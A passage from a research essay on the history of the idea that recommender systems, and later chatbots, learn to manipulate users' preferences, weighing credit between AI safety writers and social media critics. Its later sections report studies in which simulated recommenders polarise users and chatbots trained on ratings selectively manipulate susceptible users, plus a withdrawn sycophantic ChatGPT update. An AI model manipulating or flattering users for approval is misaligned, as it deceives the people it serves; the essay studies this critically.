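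His claim that he attended is more credible than his account of what he thought there. He gave that account eleven years later, after he had become a prominent campaigner on AI risk. In his May 2016 essay and April 2017 TED talk, he still attributed the manipulation to designers, and the earliest known text in which he calls the feed a runaway AI is the November 2017 lecture. He may have kept the comparison to himself for two years, or he may have thought of it later than he remembers.

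If his memory is right, he took the idea of a machine with a narrow goal from AI safety and applied it to social media himself. He doesn't say whether he told anyone at the conference. If he did, some effective altruists could have started to see feeds as an example of the problem they worried about long before Krueger and colleagues wrote about it. But he remembers thinking that social media pursued a narrow goal at everyone else's expense, and someone could believe that without suspecting that a feed can better achieve its goal by changing what people want.

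This episode also shows that a lack of recorded contact is weak evidence of independence. Until he mentioned the conference, a historian could easily have searched for contact between him and the effective altruists that predated his lecture and found none.

### Google, Oxford, Berkeley and Davos

Google employed or hosted people from both groups. In another 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris says he sent his slides on distraction to 50 colleagues and the next day found 150 people viewing them at once, then 500. Guillaume Chaslot had worked on YouTube's recommender. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and it also hosted SciFoo, a yearly gathering of about 200 people. According to HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015), Bostrom helped organise a session on AI there.

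There is no known record of Harris or Chaslot discussing feeds with DeepMind's safety researchers before 2019. Those researchers could not have taken the incentive claim from the slides, which discuss the duties of designers and not what software might learn. DeepMind also had its own recommender researchers, such as Ray Jiang, who studied feedback loops in these systems. Its safety researchers could therefore have learned how feeds work without meeting a critic.

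A caption from a 2015 dinner held by Edge, a website that brings scientists and technologists together, lists Bostrom next to Salar Kamangar, a former chief executive of YouTube (Edge, 2015). Few people were better placed than Kamangar to tell Bostrom what YouTube's recommender rewarded. But the caption doesn't show what they discussed, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already in print.

Oxford is a more promising place to look, at least for the origins of Albanie and colleagues' paper, which they wrote there. James Williams, who had left Google and helped start Time Well Spent with Harris, was a doctoral student at Oxford in the years before. Armstrong and Bostrom worked across town at the Future of Humanity Institute. No documented conversation connects Albanie and colleagues, Williams, and the two institute researchers, though any of them might have met at a seminar. The paper's references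 show no trace of local influence.

The earliest clear link between Russell's centre at Berkeley and the recommender critics is the centre's work with Jonathan Stray, a journalist and computer scientist, which came after Russell's book. Harris and many of his friends worked in San Francisco, a short train ride from the centre.

The World Economic Forum brought Russell into contact with politicians and executives. He told the Forum's podcast that he first went to its annual meeting in Davos in 2015, where economists at a dinner on the digital economy wanted to talk about AI and unemployment instead. He became co-chair of a Forum council on AI in 2016 and joined another in 2018. Daniel Barcay, Harris's colleague at the Center for Humane Technology, says in its *The Race to Build God* (2026) that the organisation had been to Davos only in 2025 and 2026. Russell may have met other critics through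 the Forum, but these sources don't document a link to Harris there before 2019.

### A podcaster and a week at TED

Sam Harris is the most plausible go-between for Russell and Tristan Harris. Sam Harris sat on a panel with Russell, Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, at an AI safety conference at Asilomar in California. The recording appeared on 30 January 2017 as Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017). On 14 April, he released his first podcast with Tristan Harris, who later recalled that it was "in a way" about the "baby AI" behind social media.

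Sam Harris could have told his guest, Tristan Harris, about the paperclip maximiser seven months before the Stanford lecture. But Tristan Harris could have heard of it elsewhere, because Bostrom had discussed it in a bestseller and Tristan Harris had probably already spent a weekend with effective altruists. Sam Harris could also have told Russell about the criticism of feeds, but by then anyone who read a newspaper could have learned about it.

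Russell and Tristan Harris also spoke at the same TED conference in April 2017. Russell's talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), is about how to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's assistant Siri, met Harris while both were rehearsing and offered to help Harris's campaign. But if each of 100 speakers had a proper conversation with ten others, any particular pair, such as Russell and Harris, would have only about a 10% chance of having talked.

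If Russell did hear Harris that week, he heard him describe a control room in which a hundred people turn the dials. That could have interested Russell in feeds twenty months before his interview with Lex Fridman. He would still have had to replace those people with a learning algorithm, and learning algorithms were his own field.

### When the critics began to talk about misaligned machines

By November 2017 Tristan Harris was using the vocabulary of AI safety with some care. In *The End Game of AI*, an excerpt from his Stanford lecture, Harris (2017) asks what the AI behind the feed "actually" wants. He says that Mark Zuckerberg may think he has programmed it to make the world more open and connected, but that Facebook turned that aim into getting people to engage. AI safety writers call this a misspecified objective.

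In *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech*, Harris (2017) takes up the familiar reply that people could always pull the plug on a dangerous machine. AI safety writers usually answer that a capable machine would have a reason to stop them. Harris answers that someone could walk into Facebook and demand that it turn off the feed, but in practice nobody can turn it off because the consequences would be too large. In his example, the obstacle is the business that depends on the feed rather than the feed itself.

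Russell made much the same point on the World Economic Forum podcast four years later, when he said that a company earning billions from an algorithm protects it, consciously or not. This isn't good evidence that he had listened to Harris, because anyone who has seen a company defend a profitable product could make the same observation. In the same excerpt, Harris calls corporations "robots" that maximise profit and speaks of "misalignment". Russell had a similar idea about corporations, but in his book he credits it to three other writers.

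The language became more dramatic as Harris's audience grew. In September 2019, a month before Russell's book came out, The Tim Ferriss Show released an interview with Harris titled *Fighting Skynet and Firewalling Attention* (2019). Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films, so the title probably draws more on those films than on AI safety research.

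### Open contact

Effective altruists were openly using the critics' work by mid-2019. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to treat feeds as one of the best problems to work on. The essay was out by 12 July, when the forum published a list of its May 2019 prizewinners that links to it. The essay opens with a quotation in which the Center for Humane Technology complains that people worry about technology surpassing human abilities but overlook the earlier point at which it exceeds human weaknesses. The Center was evidently addressing people who already worried about advanced AI.

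Vendrov and Nixon took their account of the harm from critics and former insiders, and their remedy from AI safety. The remedy was for recommenders to aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. Their essay is the first known to combine the two groups' ideas in this way. It describes the harms as "side effects" of optimising for clicks and time spent, and doesn't argue that recommenders have an incentive to change people, although Russell had already made that claim in public.

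Their main argument was that work on feeds would be good practice for aligning more powerful AI. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human life every year. If bad recommendations make that time 1% worse, the loss equals a million years of healthy life annually. They also guessed that work on feeds might reduce the risk from advanced AI by 0.01 to 0.1%. An existing estimate put the loss from that risk at 3 billion healthy years annually, so the reduction would save between 300,000 and 3 million healthy years annually. Vendrov had "very low confidence" in these numbers, but they show why someone mainly concerned with advanced AI might be interested in Facebook.

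Some AI safety researchers knew the critics' case and rejected it. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, commented that the essay offered hardly any evidence of a problem, and told readers not to send him to Tristan Harris because he had already answered some of Harris's arguments. A note added to the essay in October 2021 conceded that the evidence of harm was weak. In the comments, one of the essay's writers defended the idea that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out complex new plans. Shah thought most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. They disagreed about whether the incentive claim, which the essay had left out two years earlier, applied to real feeds.

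A reader who worked on Netflix's recommender was puzzled by the discussion. The reader argued that Netflix earns money from subscriptions, so it is misaligned with its customers only if they pay for things they don't want. That is too generous to Netflix, since someone may keep paying because of a taste Netflix helped create.

In December 2020 Tristan Harris appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice. The episode's page, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, 2020), summarises a claim from *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary featuring Tristan Harris. According to the film, algorithms try to change what people believe and enjoy so that it becomes easier to predict what will keep them on a site. Russell had published a very similar claim fourteen months earlier.

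Harris, a critic, and Russell, a safety writer, described the predictability version of the worry in similar terms. This isn't good evidence of contact, because Zuboff had been writing since 2016 about companies that profit from predictable people. Harris's explanation on the podcast also differs from Russell's. He says that machines profit by making people "more and more predictable", then describes computer models of three billion users that forecast each person's behaviour ever more accurately. Better models would make people easier to predict even if the people didn't change. Harris could have taken the phrase from Russell, Zuboff or the film's other contributors, and his explanation doesn't show which.

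After 2019 several people worked in both groups. Stray, who studied recommenders at the Partnership on AI, a body set up by technology companies, later joined Russell's centre. In 2021 he wrote a paper on aligning recommenders with human values with Vendrov, Nixon and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's former students. Joe Edelman helped start Time Well Spent and devised the measure of good time spent together that Harris praised at Couchsurfing. In 2023 he co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, which works on aligning AI with what people find meaningful. These careers show that the two groups' ideas fitted together well, but the overlap came too late to explain how either group first came to worry about preference manipulation.

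### Harris's turn to AI risk

Tristan Harris says he turned to AI in January 2023, when friends at AI companies called to warn him that the race between their employers was out of control. He told Sam Harris in 2026 that he had at first assumed a thousand people had already been working on AI safety for a decade. The callers wanted someone who could get the attention of politicians and the public. He and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, interviewed about a hundred people in AI and based a talk, The AI Dilemma, on the interviews. They gave the version transcribed by The Singju Post before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023.

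By February 2024, the programme notes for How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024) described AI as a possible threat to the entire world. At Davos in January 2026, Tristan Harris discussed alignment with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety non-profit. *The AI Doc*, a documentary featuring him, reached cinemas that March, according to the notes for Sam Harris' *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026). Tristan Harris now says he was "really wrong" in 2015 to dismiss the danger from advanced AI.

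AI safety clearly influenced a recommender critic here, but that influence began more than five years after he first called the news feed a runaway AI. It may also have affected his memories, since someone who has spent years describing social media as humanity's first encounter with misaligned AI would find it natural to remember always having seen it that way.

### How separate the two fields are now

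Most researchers did not move between the two fields as Harris did. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They use "AI ethics" to mean work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of algorithms, which overlaps with criticism of recommenders but is not the same. They searched papers from 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 for keywords from either field and used a language model to discard irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6% contained only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both.

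They then linked every pair of authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and the corresponding figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields lowers each field's figure but counts only once in the total. For every 100 such links, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a single field.

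That arithmetic works only if every author is assigned to one field or the other, but 51% of the authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. If Roytburg and Miller left these authors out of the calculation, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators, not from the division between safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a division. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

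The data start in 2020, so these figures can't show how separate the groups were between 2016 and 2019. The fields may have grown apart since then, partly because some ethics researchers came to see talk of existential risk as a distraction from present harms. Writing a paper together is also a much closer tie than hearing a talk or reading a book. All three of the early papers on feeds cite Pariser, though none of their authors wrote with him. The critics who did most to spread the worry published mainly essays, books and talks, so a network built from conference papers would leave out Harris's lecture at Stanford and any conversation he had with the effective altruists in 2015.

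## What would have been missed without the AI safety writers

The credit AI safety writers deserve depends on how much longer others would have taken to describe preference manipulation without them. That delay may differ for naming the problem, stating it formally, testing for it and proposing remedies. Their case for credit is weakest on naming, because Pariser was writing about a "you loop" by 2011 and few people outside research have heard of Krueger and colleagues' term "auto-induced distributional shift".

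### How often ideas have several finders

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that most discoveries have several independent discoverers, or would have had them if the first hadn't published. His 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, proposes that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) lists Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among those who had already had this idea.

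Merton and Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiple discoveries. The discoverers disputed who was first in 92% of the cases from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. The lack of a dispute between safety writers and social media critics is therefore weak evidence that they had nothing to dispute.

Merton saw that it is hard to call a discovery inevitable, because historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many people tried. Suppose each person working on a problem has a 10% chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88% with 20 people and 27% with three. By 2018 many people were worrying about recommendation feeds, but far fewer were asking what a learning program gains by changing its users.

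Later researchers tried to estimate how many finders a typical discovery has. One model uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events occur. If discoveries had one finder on average, 37% would have none, 37% would have one and 26% would have several, so about 42% of the discoveries that anyone made would be multiples. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that real discoveries don't fit this pattern. In four collections of cases, including Merton's, a few discoveries had far more finders than the model predicts, so the average is a poor guide to any particular idea.

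To search 40 million articles for multiples, Li and colleagues needed an automatic test of whether two discoveries are the same. They used an index of how far a paper replaces its own sources:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and its sources, and Nₖ the number that cite only the sources. If these numbers are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. Li and colleagues count papers with high scores as multiples if they replace the same most-cited source. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. Citations can show that later researchers use two papers for the same purpose, but not that their authors worked separately.

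The papers on feeds did different things, though later readers treated them as interchangeable. Albanie and colleagues imagined a feed that plans ahead, Krueger and colleagues showed that supposedly short-sighted software can behave as if it plans ahead, and Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a planner on simulated voters. Carroll and colleagues cite all three together for the claim that long-horizon recommenders have an incentive to manipulate people.

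The historian Thomas Kuhn raised a similar doubt about energy conservation, a favourite example of simultaneous discovery. In a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), he instead describes a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which scientists soon put the theory together. Preference manipulation fits Kuhn's description better than Merton's. Lanier made the influence claim in the 1990s, Pariser added the payoff claim, and Hibbard made the incentive claim without discussing feeds. We need to know how long it would have taken somebody else to combine these claims.

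Later discoverers deserve credit too. Merton argued that a second or third discoverer isn't superfluous, because the first may go unnoticed. For example, researchers largely forgot Hibbard's 2012 argument but took up Krueger and colleagues' paper, which repeated its main point.

Writers may not know where their ideas came from. Merton tells of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who numbered the tables in his textbook by page and then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis was almost certain that the handbook was in his office. He couldn't remember opening it, but he thought he might have.

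### What recommender researchers found by themselves

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied what happens when a recommender learns from choices that its own recommendations have shaped. They simulated 100 users and six recommenders, including one that picked at random and an ideal one given perfect information about what each user would enjoy. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, four of them the same, score 4/16, or 0.25.

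Users became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again when the recommenders trained only once. When the recommenders retrained at every step, all except the random one made similar users more alike than the ideal recommender did, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbours'.

This resembles the popularity bias that Ashton and Franklin later described, but it isn't preference manipulation, because the simulated users' tastes never change. Chaney and colleagues remark that recommenders may not alter people's underlying preferences, especially over short periods. Their work doesn't even contain the influence claim, although Carroll and colleagues cite it in a passage on how recommenders affect users' "internal states". A historian who relied on that passage would overestimate how much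 of the worry recommender researchers had by 2017.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, came much closer. In their simulation, a number represents a user's interest in each item. At 0 the user clicks half the time, at 1 about 73% of the time, and at 2 about 88%. The number rises by a fixed step each time the user clicks the item and falls by the same step each time the user ignores it, with larger steps for some items than others. They proved that under mild conditions, interest in an item that a recommender keeps showing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started.

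They compared five recommenders, two of which had more information about the user than any real system could have. The "Oracle" is given the user's current interests and shows the items that interest the user most. The "Optimal Oracle" is given the step sizes and shows the items with the largest steps. In an example with invented numbers, a user's interest is 1.2 in cookery videos, with a step of 0.001, and 1.0 in conspiracy videos, with a step of 0.01. The Oracle shows cookery videos, which the user initially clicks 77% of the time, compared with 73% for conspiracy videos. The Optimal Oracle shows conspiracy videos. After either kind of video had been shown 200 times, its click rate would be about 79% for cookery and 90% for conspiracies.

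Jiang and colleagues note that the Optimal Oracle maximises both long-term engagement and the speed at which interests drift. This is the payoff claim in mathematical form, and the Optimal Oracle uses the same strategy as the long-horizon news app. Their result doesn't establish the incentive claim, because they gave the Optimal Oracle the step sizes and didn't test whether a program would learn on its own that changing people's interests increases engagement.

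A recommender with a fixed stock must show some item endlessly, so as a remedy they advised adding new items at a steady rate and continuing to explore at random. But adding a little randomness to the Oracle made interests drift faster, because the program happened to show items that shifted interests in larger steps. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift.

All five researchers worked at DeepMind, so it is hard to say which group they belong to. They cite Pariser and Cass Sunstein but no AI safety work. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024) lists their paper in its references as presented at a conference on AI and ethics. If we count Jiang and colleagues as outsiders, they came within one step of the incentive claim without help from safety writers. But Shane Legg was worried about advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind, so without AI safety the company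 might have been very different or might not have existed.

### What the safety papers added

Kasirzadeh and Evans made the clearest formal contribution, though others had already drawn similar diagrams of how recommendations affect users. They call user tampering "learnable" if a recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing what users want. They say a recommender "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

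This definition separates manipulation from accident. If tastes never changed, the news app that gives up clicks at first would switch to mixed news, but one that shows outrage because it is already popular would keep showing it. The commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum did not have this distinction when they argued in April that year about whether a program "intentionally" radicalises people. Kasirzadeh and Evans published it in September.

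Their simulation shows how the strategy works. A program makes 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, so showing only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. But seeing right-wing posts makes this user keener on left-wing ones, up to a limit of a 75% click rate. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach that limit, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 recommendations would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The trained program did something similar with left-wing users, but not with the centrist user. It tested left-wing users' tastes in roughly the first quarter of the session, showed them mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, and then went back to posts they agreed with.

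The idea that opposing views can polarise people came from social scientists, who had found the effect on social media. In this simulation, the program manipulates people by showing them opposing views, which is awkward for critics of filter bubbles, who often recommend doing the same.

A master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the work to programs rewarded for polarising or depolarising people, which is closer to Chollet's warning about deliberate control. It states that it isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening, or even that current methods make it possible.

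Kasirzadeh and Evans also explained why some of the safety field's existing remedies don't work on feeds. Several of those remedies assume that what the system observes doesn't depend on the hidden preferences it might tamper with. Recommenders violate that assumption because they have to learn what people like from how they respond. Another option is to score recommendations by a model of what the user wanted at the start, but like Hibbard's 2012 rule, that model goes out of date when people's interests change on their own.

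Carroll and colleagues tried to make this kind of remedy practical. They trained a model on records of past recommendations and clicks to predict, before a new recommender was released, how it would change people's preferences. They compared the predicted changes with two standards they considered fairly safe: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, a rough substitute for leaving people alone. They then trained the recommender with a penalty for departing from these standards.

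| Simulated recommender | Engagement | Value judged by users' original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Measured by users' original preferences, the ordinary long-horizon system had slightly negative value, and the penalty fixed this. The penalty also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it is almost 30%, and few companies would accept it voluntarily. The method also depends on knowing how preferences lead to choices, which the researchers could specify for simulated users but would have to guess for real ones. Still, the penalty removes some of the system's reward for causing drift in users' interests, whereas Jiang and colleagues' remedy slows all drift. None of the recommender research described here had proposed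 anything similar to the penalty.

Accounts of this work can exaggerate what safety writers did. Carroll and colleagues' conference slides list four papers on incentives for manipulation, the earliest from 2020 and all by people connected with AI safety. Carroll and colleagues left Albanie and colleagues' 2017 article out of the slides, though they cite it in their paper. CITRIS, a University of California research institute that supports some of the researchers, announced that Carroll and colleagues' study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate" people's preferences, beliefs and mood, but the study had shown this only for simulated users. Any credit for raising the alarm has to take into account that some people came to believe a claim nobody had shown to be true.

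### From feeds to chatbots

Companies train chatbots partly on what people approve of, so a chatbot might also learn to change its users or their ratings. Micah Carroll moved from studying feeds to studying this question. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out bad answers during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The chatbots gained better ratings, which users can give without their preferences changing.

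In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. This was mostly the accidental kind of harm, since a chatbot doesn't have to create people's taste for flattery.

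*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. So flattery changed people's views and would probably have brought them back, but the experiments don't show that the change in views would have been the reason. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment left the same gap in the payoff claim for X.

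Safety researchers at Anthropic had already reported in 2023 that people's ratings sometimes favour a flattering answer over a correct one. OpenAI still released its update, so that particular warning didn't prevent the mistake.

### How many years did they save?

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the discoveries were independent. Suppose also that without the safety writers, others would have reached the same point one year later if the discoveries were independent, and four years later if they weren't. The expected delay is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 years. These inputs are invented, and changing them changes the result considerably.

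| Chance of independence | Delay if independent | Delay if not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 year | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | 1 year | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.3 | 1 year | 4 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.6 | None | 4 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.6 | 1 year | 10 years | 4.6 years |

Whether the discoveries were independent has a fairly small effect on the estimated gain from the AI safety writers. If the delay without them would have been one year given independence and four years otherwise, raising the probability of independence by ten percentage points reduces the gain by only 0.3 years. The longer delay is harder to guess and can matter more. Independence also doesn't guarantee a short delay, since a second person may work something out without help but ten years later.

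A single figure is also misleading because the time saved differs widely across the four contributions. Safety writers saved none on naming the problem, because the critics already had names for most of it. They probably saved little on stating the incentive claim for feeds, since Albanie and colleagues stated it in January 2017 with only a loose connection to AI safety, although the claim might have taken longer to get noticed. For testing, a year or two seems reasonable, because Jiang and colleagues needed only to replace their all-knowing program with one that learns. Safety writers probably saved the most time, perhaps three or four years, on remedies that remove the incentive, since nobody else seems to have been working on them.

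The benefit of having a remedy earlier also depends on what people do with it. None of these papers reports that a platform has adopted its remedy. If no company ever does, a remedy that arrived four years early will have helped only other researchers.

The most serious objection to the calculation is that nobody can observe these delays. Once an idea is in print, people who would have found it later read about it instead. The closest thing to an observation is the 28-month gap between Albanie and colleagues' paper and the workshop version of a paper by Krueger and colleagues, who made a similar argument, apparently without knowing of the first. But we can measure that gap only because a second group found the idea. An average of the known gaps would be too short, because it would leave out ideas that would have taken decades to be found again.

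It is also unclear what would have happened without AI safety writers. If Krueger and Carroll had never heard of AI risk, they might have become recommender researchers and found the problem sooner, or they might equally have gone into another field, such as medical imaging. The calculation can't settle this, but it shows how much a disagreement matters. If two people accept the delays of one and four years but put the chance of independence at 0.3 and 0.9, their estimates of the expected delay differ by 1.8 years.
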